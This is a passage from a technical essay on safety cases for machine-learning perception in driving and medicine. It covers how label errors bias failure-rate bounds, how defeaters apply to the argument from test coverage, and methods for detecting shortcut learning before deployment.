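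If the model fails on some test images, the binomial distribution gives the bound in the same way. The bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5% for 95% confidence, or 0.01% for 99.99% confidence.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a component that must recognise stop signs on German public roads. The component fails dangerously if it misses a sign without marking its answer as doubtful. The developers must show with 99.99% confidence that the rate of such failures is at most 0.002, using 100,000 test images that all contain a stop sign. A component with a failure rate of exactly 0.002 would fail on about 200 of them, so the developers have to see fewer than 149 failures to reach that confidence.

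A much smaller test of 4,601 images would also be enough if it had no misses. But showing the same failure rate in each of the 16,856 cells of the road-sign example, at only 95% confidence, would take 1,497 images per cell with no misses, or about 25 million images in total.

Kläs and colleagues state the three assumptions that the calculation depends on: the developers have not used the test images before, the images represent the roads where the car will drive, and the labels are right.

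### Adding wrong labels to the bound

Kläs and colleagues include the probability of a wrong label, *p*_lf, in the failure rate calculation. They reject the alternative of labelling as carefully as is practical and ignoring the remaining errors, because in their experience few projects could afford labels good enough to make those errors negligible.

Every real failure is either one that the test records or one that a wrong label hides. The hidden failures cannot outnumber the wrong labels, so

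true failure rate ≤ failure rate measured with the recorded labels + *p*_lf.

This is a worst case, in which every wrong label hides a failure. Kläs and colleagues consider it safer than assuming that the model does equally well on correctly and wrongly labelled images, because images that are hard to label also tend to be hard for a model.

In their example, *p*_lf is 0.001, which uses up half of the permitted 0.002. The developers now have to see fewer than 64 misses instead of 149. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger test.

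| Test images | Most misses allowed, perfect labels | Most misses allowed, 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 148 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,835 | about 884 |

As the test grows, the permitted share of misses rises towards 0.2% if every label is correct, but stays below 0.1% if 0.1% of the labels are wrong. If 0.2% of the labels were wrong, no test result could meet the target. Of the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues examined, only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had a measured label error rate below 0.2%. A set of stop-sign images would have its own error rate, but its labels would need to be more accurate than those of the other nine datasets.

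Kläs and colleagues also account for conditions after the test, when the component is in use. They assume that it operates outside its intended conditions 0.05% of the time, for instance across the French border, and count all of that time as failure. They also include two safeguards, a monitor that prevents some failures by flagging doubtful answers and a GPS check that detects some use outside Germany. The table shows the upper bound that the test must establish for the failure rate.

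| What the argument includes | Perfect labels | 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| The same, with the monitor | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| The same, with the monitor and GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

When labels are wrong, the calculation may overstate how many failures the monitor catches. In the example, the monitor flags 85 of about 200 failures, which supports a detection rate of at least 30%. The developers could measure this rate only on failures they saw, but the calculation also applies it to failures that wrong labels hide. If the monitor caught none of the hidden failures, the limit of 0.0011 would drop to about 0.0007.

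The value of *p*_lf is itself an estimate. Kläs and colleagues suggest deriving it from how often annotators agree, but this misses any error that all the annotators make. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), the developers first find and correct wrong labels, then estimate how many remain and allow for them in the test result.

### Objects that nobody labelled

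When an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, the test data contain no label for that pedestrian. The test therefore counts no failure if the model also overlooks the pedestrian, and it counts a false alarm if the model finds the pedestrian.

Let *u* be the share of objects without a label, *m*_L the model's miss rate on labelled objects and *m*_U its miss rate on unlabelled ones. The test measures only *m*_L, but

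true miss rate = (1 − *u*) × *m*_L + *u* × *m*_U.

Subtracting *m*_L gives the bias, *u* × (*m*_U − *m*_L). If the model misses labelled and unlabelled objects equally often, the bias is zero, however many labels are missing. Labels that annotators leave out at random therefore do not bias this estimate.

For an illustration, take *u* = 0.024, *m*_L = 0.001 and *m*_U = 0.5. The value of *u* is close to the rate of missing boxes that Penquitt and colleagues found in KITTI under their strict rule, and the other two are invented. The true miss rate is then

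0.976 × 0.001 + 0.024 × 0.5 ≈ 0.013,

which is thirteen times the measured rate. Judged by its test result, this detector misses half as many objects as a target of 0.002 permits. In fact it misses more than six times as many as permitted, and over 90% of its misses are objects without a label. To meet the target with these values of *u* and *m*_L, it would have to find about 96% of the objects that the annotators overlooked. The worst case of Kläs and colleagues corresponds to *m*_U = 1, which gives a true rate of about 0.025.

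The earlier study of KITTI pedestrians by Penquitt and colleagues suggests how large *m*_U can be. They found 330 clearly recognisable pedestrians, at least 25 pixels tall, whose original label was missing (218) or badly placed (112). Even when they accepted detections with very low confidence, the detector YOLOX missed 44% of these pedestrians and Cascade R-CNN missed 21%. With the other values from the illustration, the true miss rates would be about 0.012 and 0.006. The 44% and 21% are only rough substitutes for *m*_U, because a third of the pedestrians did have a label and more than half of the other 218 were in areas deliberately left unlabelled. But a car would have to ignore most low-confidence detections, so its detector would miss more pedestrians.

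Annotators and models tend to miss the same objects because both work from the same image, where a distant or half-hidden pedestrian covers few pixels. Training can increase this overlap, since a detector normally learns to treat unlabeled objects as background. If annotators regularly skip small pedestrians, the model learns to skip them too.

Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. In a numerical example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the older test detects half of the patients with the disease, and the new one detects 80%. If the two tests miss patients independently, the comparison correctly gives 80% for the new test. If their results among these patients have a correlation of 0.4, the comparison gives 96%, so the new test seems to miss 4% of patients instead of 20%. The illustration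 with *m*_U = 0.5 implies a stronger correlation, about 0.67. But with a correlation of 0.4 and the same *u* and *m*_L, the true miss rate would still be about 0.006, six times the measured one.

Whether labels from the same image are good enough depends on the claim. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, considers them adequate for claiming that a model finds what experts can see on an X-ray, but not for claiming that it detects the disease. A driving safety case is like the second claim, because it is about pedestrians on the road, including those nobody can make out in the camera image. Another sensor could provide more independent labels, though these can also be wrong. In the review's example, a three-dimensional dental scan is independent of the X-ray but still misses about a tenth of the cases that tissue samples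 reveal.

### More images, same bias

A larger test narrows the uncertainty around *m*_L, not around the true miss rate. If the detector in the illustration misses 100 of 100,000 labelled objects, the upper bound on *m*_L at 99.99% confidence is about 0.0014. If it misses 1,000 of a million, the bound falls to about 0.0011. The true miss rate is 0.013 in both cases, so the larger test makes the developers more certain of a figure that is far too low.

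More data could help only if the new labels were better, because *u* and *m*_U stay the same when the same annotators follow the same procedure. Even a test with no misses could understate the failure rate. By the rule of three, 3,000 labelled objects without a miss would bound the rate at 0.001, but the overlooked objects alone would contribute 0.012.

*u* and *m*_U are probably both higher in some coverage cells, such as those at night, so the bias there would be larger than the dataset average.

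### Wrong labels that make a model look worse

Wrong labels can also make the measured failure rate too high. If 100 of the 100,000 images labelled "stop sign" show no stop sign, a model that correctly reports no stop sign in those images is counted as failing 100 times, which alone would exceed the limit of 63 failures.

For a yes-or-no question, a short calculation shows which way the bias goes. Let *e* be the share of images the model gets wrong, *r* the share of wrong labels and *b* the share of images where both are wrong. The test counts a failure when exactly one of them is wrong, so

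measured failure rate = *e* + *r* − 2*b*.

The measured rate is too high if the model reproduces fewer than half of the wrong labels, and too low if it reproduces more than half. If the model and the labels are each wrong on 0.1% of images, independently of each other, the measured rate is about 0.2%. If they are wrong on the same images, it is zero. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* also reports that independent errors in the reference labels commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better.

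Overstating a failure rate also causes problems. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) studies classifiers whose decision threshold is set to keep one kind of mistake below 5%. When the threshold was set using wrong labels, the true rate of that mistake was far below 5%, but the other kind became very common. A car whose stop-sign detector was tuned this way might brake for signs that are not there.

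Developers will naturally recheck the images on which their model seems to fail. If they recheck only those images, they correct label errors that lower the model's measured accuracy but miss those that raise it. Guo's results on the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet show how much this matters. When Guo accepted the corrected labels as well as the original ones, which can only turn failures into successes, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only the corrected labels, on the images that contained an ImageNet object, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. In that second comparison, 26% of the model's apparent errors were correct answers, and 13% of its apparent successes were wrong.

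### Rankings and absolute rates

Researchers often use test sets to find the best model, and wrong labels matter less for this purpose. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet classifiers before and after removing the label errors they had found, and the ranking hardly changed. Guo's corrections on ImageNet-Hard moved the ten best of 103 models by at most two places. The six detectors that Penquitt and colleagues tested on COCO kept nearly the same order with the new labels, although the best detector's average precision fell from 56.9% to 52.1%.

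Suppose a second detector misses 0.3% of labelled objects, compared with 0.1% for the first, and both miss half of the unlabelled ones. The formula for missing labels then gives true miss rates of about 1.3% for the first detector and 1.5% for the second. The test ranks them correctly, but both are far above a target of 0.2%. A stable ranking doesn't help a safety case, which has to show that one particular model is good enough.

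Rankings are also less stable when some models make the same errors as the labels and others do not. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that an imperfect reference strongly distorted the difference between two tests only in this situation. Something similar seems to have happened with KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues compared three detectors fine-tuned on its original labels with three open-vocabulary detectors, which search for objects described in words. The table gives their average precision.

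| Detector | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Fine-tuned | 78.5% | 27.3% |
| YOLOv8-L | Fine-tuned | 74.7% | 26.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Fine-tuned | 65.3% | 26.7% |
| Grounding DINO | Open-vocabulary | 29.2% | 39.4% |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | Open-vocabulary | 19.9% | 24.4% |
| OWL-ViT | Open-vocabulary | 9.3% | 9.6% |

With the new labels, Grounding DINO went from fourth place to first. These labels include many small objects and the areas that KITTI had deliberately left out, so the fine-tuned detectors lost points partly for following the old convention. But a detector that had learned its annotators' oversights would lose points in the same way.

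Northcutt and colleagues found a related effect in larger classifiers, which reproduced systematic label errors more often than smaller ones. They tested 34 models on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which crowd workers had agreed on a different label. The large network NASNet ranked first and the small ResNet-18 last when scored against the original, wrong labels, but correcting the labels moved NASNet to 29th and ResNet-18 to first. If such images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 in overall accuracy on corrected labels.

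Northcutt and colleagues do not establish the cause. Larger models may fit the errors in the training labels more closely, or researchers may have tuned those models to score well on this test set. The choice of images probably also contributed. The team used a ResNet-50 to help select them, and kept those for which workers preferred its prediction to the original label. This favours models that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second.

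More recent results suggest that training on a dataset's labels may matter more than size. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on the 48,114 ImageNet images that contain an object from its classes, 4,150 of which had a wrong original label. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet labels, scored 91.33% against the original labels and 91.38% against the new ones. On the mislabelled images, it named a correct object 34% of the time, and its overall scores imply that it gave the wrong original label at least 33% of the time. The general-purpose model GPT-5.4 was less accurate overall, at 77.6% against the new labels, but it named a correct object in 44% of the mislabelled images.

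## Which step of the argument from coverage do these findings defeat?

Reasoning is defeasible when new information can justify giving up the conclusion even though every premise is still true. The argument from coverage to safety is defeasible because full cells and correct labels make safe behaviour more likely but do not guarantee it.

Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes two kinds of defeater. Someone who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white. A black swan is a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to think the conclusion is false. Suppose instead that Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that some swans are not white, and a reliable friend warns that Herbert is incompetent. The warning removes the reason for believing the report, but it is not evidence that all swans are white, since Herbert could be right by luck. Pollock calls this an undercutting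 defeater, one that attacks the step from the evidence to the conclusion.

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) brought both kinds into safety engineering and added undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence itself. Their *Eliminative Induction* illustrates all three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, the conclusion is false. If Tweety is a bat, the premise is false, although the conclusion happens to be true. If Tweety is a chick of a species that flies, the premise is true but no longer supports the conclusion.

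### Three findings, three kinds of defeater

| Finding | Kind of defeater | What it attacks | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can learn shortcuts from full cells | Undercutting | The inference from full, correctly labelled cells to a learned task | This model learned the task |
| Some labels are wrong | Undermining | The premise that the labels are right, and the test results | The system is safe |
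| The system fails too often inside its operating domain | Rebutting | The conclusion that it is acceptably safe there | Every cell is full and every label right |

Shortcuts undercut the argument from coverage because the inference can fail even when the premises are true, as in Puli and colleagues' linear task. They also undercut the later step from test results to behaviour in use if the test images contain the same cue as the training images.

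The safety case templates for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list insufficient test coverage as a typical source of doubt. Filling the empty cells addresses that doubt, but not the doubt about shortcuts, which concerns what a model learns once the cells are full.

Goodenough and colleagues list a wrong test oracle as one of the undermining defeaters for a successful software test. The oracle is whatever decides if the software passed. In an image test the label is the oracle, so a label error is a close parallel.

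Whether a failure rebuts the conclusion depends on what the developers claimed. In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, the claim is that the detector misses at most 0.2% of signs, so one miss does not contradict it. With 100,000 correctly labelled images, fewer than 149 misses would support the claim at 99.99% confidence, about 255 or more would refute it at the same confidence, and a number in between would do neither.

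A rebutting defeater can itself be defeated. If the misses that seemed to refute a safety claim turn out to be correct answers marked wrong because the labels were wrong, like some of those Guo found in ImageNet-Hard, the original argument holds again.

### The random-sample defence

Developers can reply that they don't need to know how the model works. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, states the condition for acceptable safety without mentioning the model's decision rule. Let *P*(*i*) be the probability that the system meets input *i* in its operating domain. Counting only inputs that satisfy the assumptions about that domain, the condition is

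(sum of *P*(*i*) over inputs the model handles safely) / (sum of *P*(*i*) over all inputs) ≥ AC,

where AC is the lowest acceptable probability of safe behaviour.

If a tester draws images independently and at random from this distribution, and all the labels are right, each test image has the same probability of producing a failure as an image in use. The binomial bound therefore holds whether the model relies on the sign itself or on its pole. A shortcut that causes one failure per 1,000 images in use will cause about one per 1,000 in the test.

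This is a good defence of testing, but it does not repair the argument from coverage. The defence infers behaviour in use directly from a random sample, without relying on the count of full cells or the claim that the model learned the task.

It also requires a sample that is hard to get. Burton points out that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. The estimate has to be more exact when the permitted failure rate is lower.

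Goodenough and colleagues raised similar doubts about the keypad of a medical device. The absence of user errors in the logs is evidence that the key markings are clear, unless there were too few trials or the users or conditions were atypical. In their example, the developers had dealt only with the number of trials. An image test can go wrong in the same ways.

**Correlations can change in use.** Let *c* be the share of images in which cue and label conflict, *f*ₐ the failure rate where they agree and *f*_c the rate where they conflict. The overall rate is

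(1 − *c*) × *f*ₐ + *c* × *f*_c.

Suppose a detector recognises stop signs partly by their standard pole. One stop sign in 1,000 is on a temporary stand instead, and the detector misses 50% of these but only 0.05% of signs on standard poles. A random test would correctly measure a miss rate of about 0.1%. If roadworks raise the share of temporary stands to one in 100, the miss rate rises to about 0.55%, even though neither the model nor the list of operating conditions has changed. A detector that missed both kinds of sign equally often would have the same miss rate as before.

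**Cells can be too rare to test.** If a cell accounts for one image in 100,000, a random test set of 100,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none from it. Even if the model failed on every image in the cell, its overall failure rate would rise by only 0.001 percentage points. That may be tolerable if the cell contains speed-limit signs, but not if it contains children crossing a road in fog. Claiming 95% accuracy in this cell requires 59 images from it, and finding them would take about 5.9 million random images.

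Common cells can also contain too few images to show that the error rate is low. If the 16,856 cells in the road-sign example were equally common, 100,000 random images would put about six in each. A model that classified all six correctly could still have an error rate as high as 39% in that cell, at 95% confidence.

**A test set filled cell by cell is not a random sample.** Suppose developers collect equal numbers of sign images for clear days and rainy nights, but the car meets 99% of its signs on clear days and 1% on rainy nights. If the model misses 0.05% of signs on clear days and 5% on rainy nights, its average miss rate is about 2.5% on the test set but only about 0.1% in use. Developers can correct this by weighting each cell's result by how often its conditions occur in use.

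The weights do not help if the images within a cell are unrepresentative. A team might fill the cell for rainy nights by driving one road on one evening, where every sign has the same kind of pole. The test could then miss the shortcut completely. Synthetic images raise a similar problem. So the ways of filling cells that make a coverage claim easiest to support can also make the random-sample defence harder to use.

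### Do findings about other models count against this one?

Most of the evidence about shortcuts comes from research models and public datasets, so a developer may object that nobody has found one in the model at issue.

The objection does not account for an unstated generalisation in the coverage argument, roughly that a model trained on full, correctly labelled cells has usually learned the task. Applying that generalisation to a particular model is what Pollock calls a statistical syllogism: this is an A, As are very probably Bs, so this is a B unless something defeats the inference. The inference needs grounds for the generalisation, and the published failures weaken those grounds for every model, including one that nobody has examined. Because the developers claim that the system is safe, they need to provide better grounds.

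The published failures also do not justify concluding that this model probably uses a harmful shortcut. A critic would first need to know how common such shortcuts are among similar models. Researchers mostly chose datasets with strong, known cues, so their results are weak evidence of how common shortcuts are elsewhere. Even on those datasets, models with similar ordinary accuracy could differ widely in accuracy on their worst group, as they did on UrbanCars.

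General doubts can also arguably be set aside. The doubt that "the model may rely on a cue nobody has thought of" applies to every trained model, including the safest, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise more doubts, but would stop when no further doubt is credible. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain in *Defeater Cards* that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work."

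Doubts are also easy to produce. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, claims from two safety cases, one for a particle accelerator's protection system and one for a drone battery. With no other information about the systems, the model missed fewer than 15% of the defeaters that human analysts had written, but it also produced far-fetched ones, such as budget constraints. The defeaters it missed often questioned an unstated assumption, as the doubt about shortcuts does.

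A way to tell useful doubts from empty ones comes from Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. They recommend asking how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure of this is

log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)],

where *E* is the evidence and *C* the claim. Take *C* to be "the model learned the task", and suppose that the only alternative is a shortcut. If cue and label agree in every test image, a model with the shortcut passes as easily as one without it. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so a pass gives no support to *C*. If a model that learned the task had a 90% chance of passing a different test and a model with the shortcut a 5% chance, the ratio would be 18.

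The doubt about shortcuts is therefore more than a general worry when it identifies a test that could not have distinguished the intended rule from the shortcut. The published findings seem to justify requiring developers to show that their tests could do so for plausible cues, such as the background. After that, a critic should have to name another cue or give a reason to suspect one. If the developers' case rests on a truly random sample, the critic would also need a reason to expect the correlation to change, or to think that an average failure rate is not enough.

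Findings about label errors carry over to new datasets more easily. Northcutt and colleagues found such errors in all ten datasets they examined, and a developer can estimate the error rate in another dataset by carefully relabelling a random sample.

### What an open doubt does to a safety case

Bloomfield and colleagues set out a rule for such doubts in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases. Each claim is true, false or unsupported. Anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument, even a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The affected claim then becomes unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe.

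The developers have to investigate the defeater. If they refute it, the argument stands. If they confirm it, they have to change the argument, and perhaps the system. They can also accept it as a residual doubt, but must then justify tolerating the risk, given its likelihood and impact.

If someone attaches the doubt about poles to the claim that the detector learned to recognise stop signs, the safety claim immediately becomes unsupported. It remains unsupported if tests then confirm that the detector relies on the pole. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that concluding the safety claim is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, because a claim can be true even when one argument for it fails. For example, the car might still stop safely because it also has a map of stop signs.

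Rushby's standard in *Indefeasible Assurance*, which underlies this rule, requires so much confidence in the justification that one cannot imagine new information that would change the judgement. Because it is easy to imagine a shortcut that nobody has listed, developers will seldom be able to refute the general doubt outright, and will more often have to accept some of it as residual.

One objection is that the rule lets a single vague sentence delay an entire safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues intend open defeaters to be temporary, and investigators can dismiss an unwarranted one. But each dismissal takes work, and software can now generate doubts faster than people can examine them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests prioritizing defeaters by their effect on the argument, the chance that they are right and the effort needed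 to resolve them.

The rule also ignores degrees of doubt. Goodenough and colleagues instead count how many of the identified defeaters the developers have eliminated. For the claim that the keypad markings are clear, the developers had eliminated four of six, written 4|6. The count shows progress, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a serious one, and it changes if one doubt is split into three. Goodenough and colleagues pay more attention to which doubts remain than to the total.

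Assurance 2.0 uses probabilities alongside its rule to express the size of a doubt, mainly to decide where to direct effort. By default, the doubt in a claim is the sum of the doubts in the claims that support it. Barrett and colleagues applied this to part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in a claim with seven components, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each. In the five-step argument from coverage, a 10% doubt about whether the model learned the task would by itself rule out 95% confidence in the conclusion.

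Deciding how far a doubt should spread also takes judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that any rule for this can be disputed, since a fault near the top of an argument may also cast doubt on the parts below it. In the Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing safety cases, experts decide how far the doubt spreads.

For shortcuts, the hardest judgement is whether to accept a residual doubt. The rule requires a justification but cannot ensure that it is a good one. Reviewers may not see the doubts that developers considered. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague who calls a safety argument "a brief, not a debate", but they add that reviewers may want to know how developers dealt with opposing views.

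### Recording why a doubt was dismissed

Gohar and colleagues propose a standard form for keeping this information, the "Defeater Card". They based it on 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, which they drew up after reviewing 46 papers. The card records the claim under attack, why the doubt matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developers responded. It also records the defeater's status, such as open, mitigated or residual, and the reasons for including or later dismissing it, so that a reviewer can check those reasons.

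A shortened card for the invented stop-sign example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected claim | The detector learned to recognise stop signs in every listed condition |
| Defeater | It may rely on the standard pole |
| Source | Studies of other models; no such failure seen in this one |
| Frequency | One stop sign in 1,000 is on a temporary stand |
| Possible impact | If the detector missed all of these and 0.05% of the others, it would miss about 0.15% of signs; the limit is 0.2% |
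| Status | Residual |
| Reopen if | More than 1.5 stop signs in 1,000 are on temporary stands |

A reviewer can use the entries to challenge the decision, for instance by asking how the developers counted the temporary stands or why an average over all signs is the right limit. The entries also show the system's maintainers which change in the world would make the decision out of date.

There is little evidence that such cards work in practice. Gohar and colleagues present two case studies, on drones and molecular programming, and have published twelve more example cards, but they have not run a user study. They warn that filling in cards takes time and that developers could still do "defeater hacking", for example by documenting many minor doubts and leaving out serious ones.

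A card is also much less useful when nobody has identified the cue. The developers could record the general doubt and their reasons for accepting it, but not how often the cue conflicts with the label or which changes should prompt them to reconsider.

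## Can a shortcut that nobody listed be found before deployment?

A developer who suspects that a detector relies on the pole can photograph stop signs without one. If nobody has thought of the pole, the developer needs another way to discover it. Researchers have tried testing models on data from elsewhere, removing parts of the input, inspecting explanations of a model's decisions, and searching automatically for recurring cues and failures. Most of these methods still require some prior knowledge of the cue or the task.

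### Data from other sources

A correlation that exists only in the first hospital's data won't hold at another hospital, so testing a model there can reveal a shortcut that nobody listed. But the test can miss a shortcut that is present in both hospitals' data, as DeGrave and colleagues showed with their COVID-19 models.

Chest drains are a natural example. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to let the air out, so a tube on an X-ray suggests someone has already made the diagnosis. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) developed a network on 24,000 images from Stanford's CheXpert collection. They tested it on other CheXpert images and on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing scores 0.5.

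| Patients with a collapsed lung in the test | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Half have a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| All have a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| None has a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

A tester who saw only the top row would see a modest drop at the new hospital. The other rows show that the AUC fell by 0.036 for patients with drains and by 0.112 for patients without them, so the shortcut seems to have transferred better than the rest of what the network had learned. The network did worst on patients without drains, including those with an undiagnosed collapsed lung.

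The team could compare these groups only because people had labelled the drains after an earlier study raised the suspicion. The comparison also isn't an intervention test, so patients with drains may look different in other ways that explain part of the gap.

### Estimating the loss without outside data

Developers often have no data from a second source. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to estimate how a model would do elsewhere using only the original data. They randomly rearrange the pixels within each image, which destroys every shape but keeps the number of pixels at each brightness. They then train a new model on the scrambled images. A doctor could diagnose nothing from them, so if the new model beats guessing, the researchers attribute its success to differences in how the hospital collected the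 data, such as scanner settings. Their estimate is

estimated outside AUC = AUC on the original source − AUC after scrambling + 0.5.

They scrambled heart recordings, lung sounds and medical notes in a similar way, and compared the estimates with real results for 11 pairs of training and outside data. These are some of the pairs:

| Training data and outside data | Original source | After scrambling | Estimate | Measured outside |
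|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| X-rays, CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans of the lungs | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Ong Ly and colleagues report that the estimates come within 4% of the outside results on average, but in that average, overestimates partly cancel underestimates. The average absolute error across the 11 pairs is about 0.05, compared with about 0.17 when assuming that a model would do as well elsewhere as on its original source. That assumption was at least as accurate as the estimate in three pairs, all of which used CheXpert for training.

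The ECG result illustrates a weakness of training a model on scrambled data, which can show that a cue is available but not that the original model depends on it. The scrambled recordings predicted the diagnosis almost as well as the intact ones, so the formula implied that the original model had learned almost nothing of medical value. Yet that model scored 0.70 on outside data.

Scrambling also destroys any cue that consists of a shape or position. In the stars-and-moons example of Geirhos and colleagues, the network relied on location, which scrambling would hide because moving a star to another corner doesn't change the number of white pixels. Scrambling would also remove a stop sign's pole. Ong Ly and colleagues accept that such cues can make their estimate too high. A high score on scrambled data is therefore a useful warning, but a score near 0.5 rules out only cues that survive scrambling.

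### Removing the relevant part of the input

Masking requires the developer to know where the relevant evidence is, but not what the shortcut might be. The developer removes that evidence and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. To test a stop-sign detector, for example, a developer could erase the sign from an image and leave everything else. If the detector still reports a sign, it is responding to something in the surroundings. ContextShift keeps the object and changes its surroundings instead.

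In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) masked parts of 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection and tested how well networks could detect five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Networks trained and tested on images with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. Networks trained on complete images did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs.

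A radiology resident looked at a small sample of the masked images. In those without lungs, the resident found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. This makes it unlikely that the networks relied only on ordinary medical signs outside the lungs, though some such signs exist. Masking also creates images unlike those in training, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of masked image.

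The same team's glaucoma results looked much more reassuring. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and in particular from the size of the cup at its centre relative to the whole disc. Sourget and colleagues used 1,345 eye photographs:

| Images used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Complete image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Disc removed | 0.58 |
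| Rectangle around the disc removed | 0.44 |

The networks needed the disc to detect glaucoma, as they should. The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc only in the images of patients with glaucoma. For networks trained on the disc alone, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0. These networks seemed to use a larger visible area as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size alone does not indicate the disease. Enlarging the visible area differs slightly from enlarging the disc, so the result suggests but does not prove that the networks use disc size as a shortcut.

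Removing the whole disc could not have revealed this problem, because the suspected cue is part of the disc. The researchers found it by testing disc size specifically, because they knew that relying on size was a plausible mistake. With a road sign, masking could likewise show that a model relies on the pole, but not that it relies on a maker's mark or a scratch on the sign itself.

### Explanations of the model's decisions

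Another approach is to use a saliency map, which colours each pixel of an input by its estimated influence on the output. Sourget and colleagues used these maps to find that their chest X-ray network relied partly on pacemakers, a natural shortcut, to recognise an enlarged heart. In the eye photographs, the maps highlighted the optic disc, but they could not show whether the network was using the disc's size or the relative size of its cup.

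The best-known test of whether explanations can reveal unlisted shortcuts used planted ones, which researchers add to the training data so that they know what a method should find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class.

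When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, saliency maps usually highlighted it. The blur was much harder to detect. When the cue was unknown, the researchers could examine only ordinary images, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. The maps also gave false alarms by highlighting the tag for networks that did not use it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with each of three types of explanation, so the explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. The median fell to 2 only for participants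 who had been warned and used a concept test, which measures how strongly a model responds to a named concept such as "stripes".

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may still help with unknown cues, and proposed a way to compare different types of explanation on one scale. Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*. They planted a barely visible pattern that imitated a faulty camera sensor. With one popular explanation method, the maps for the affected networks differed from those for clean networks by 15.9, compared with 7.5 between two sets of clean networks. But an auditor rarely has a clean network for comparison, and having one would almost solve the problem.

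Concept tests have improved since then, but they still need a named concept. The method in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) can show where in an image an object detector uses a concept such as "wheel", but a user must first supply examples with and without wheels. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separate features, need no such examples. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that they work best on simple cues and often find nothing useful on data that differ from the training data.

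### Looking for several cues at once

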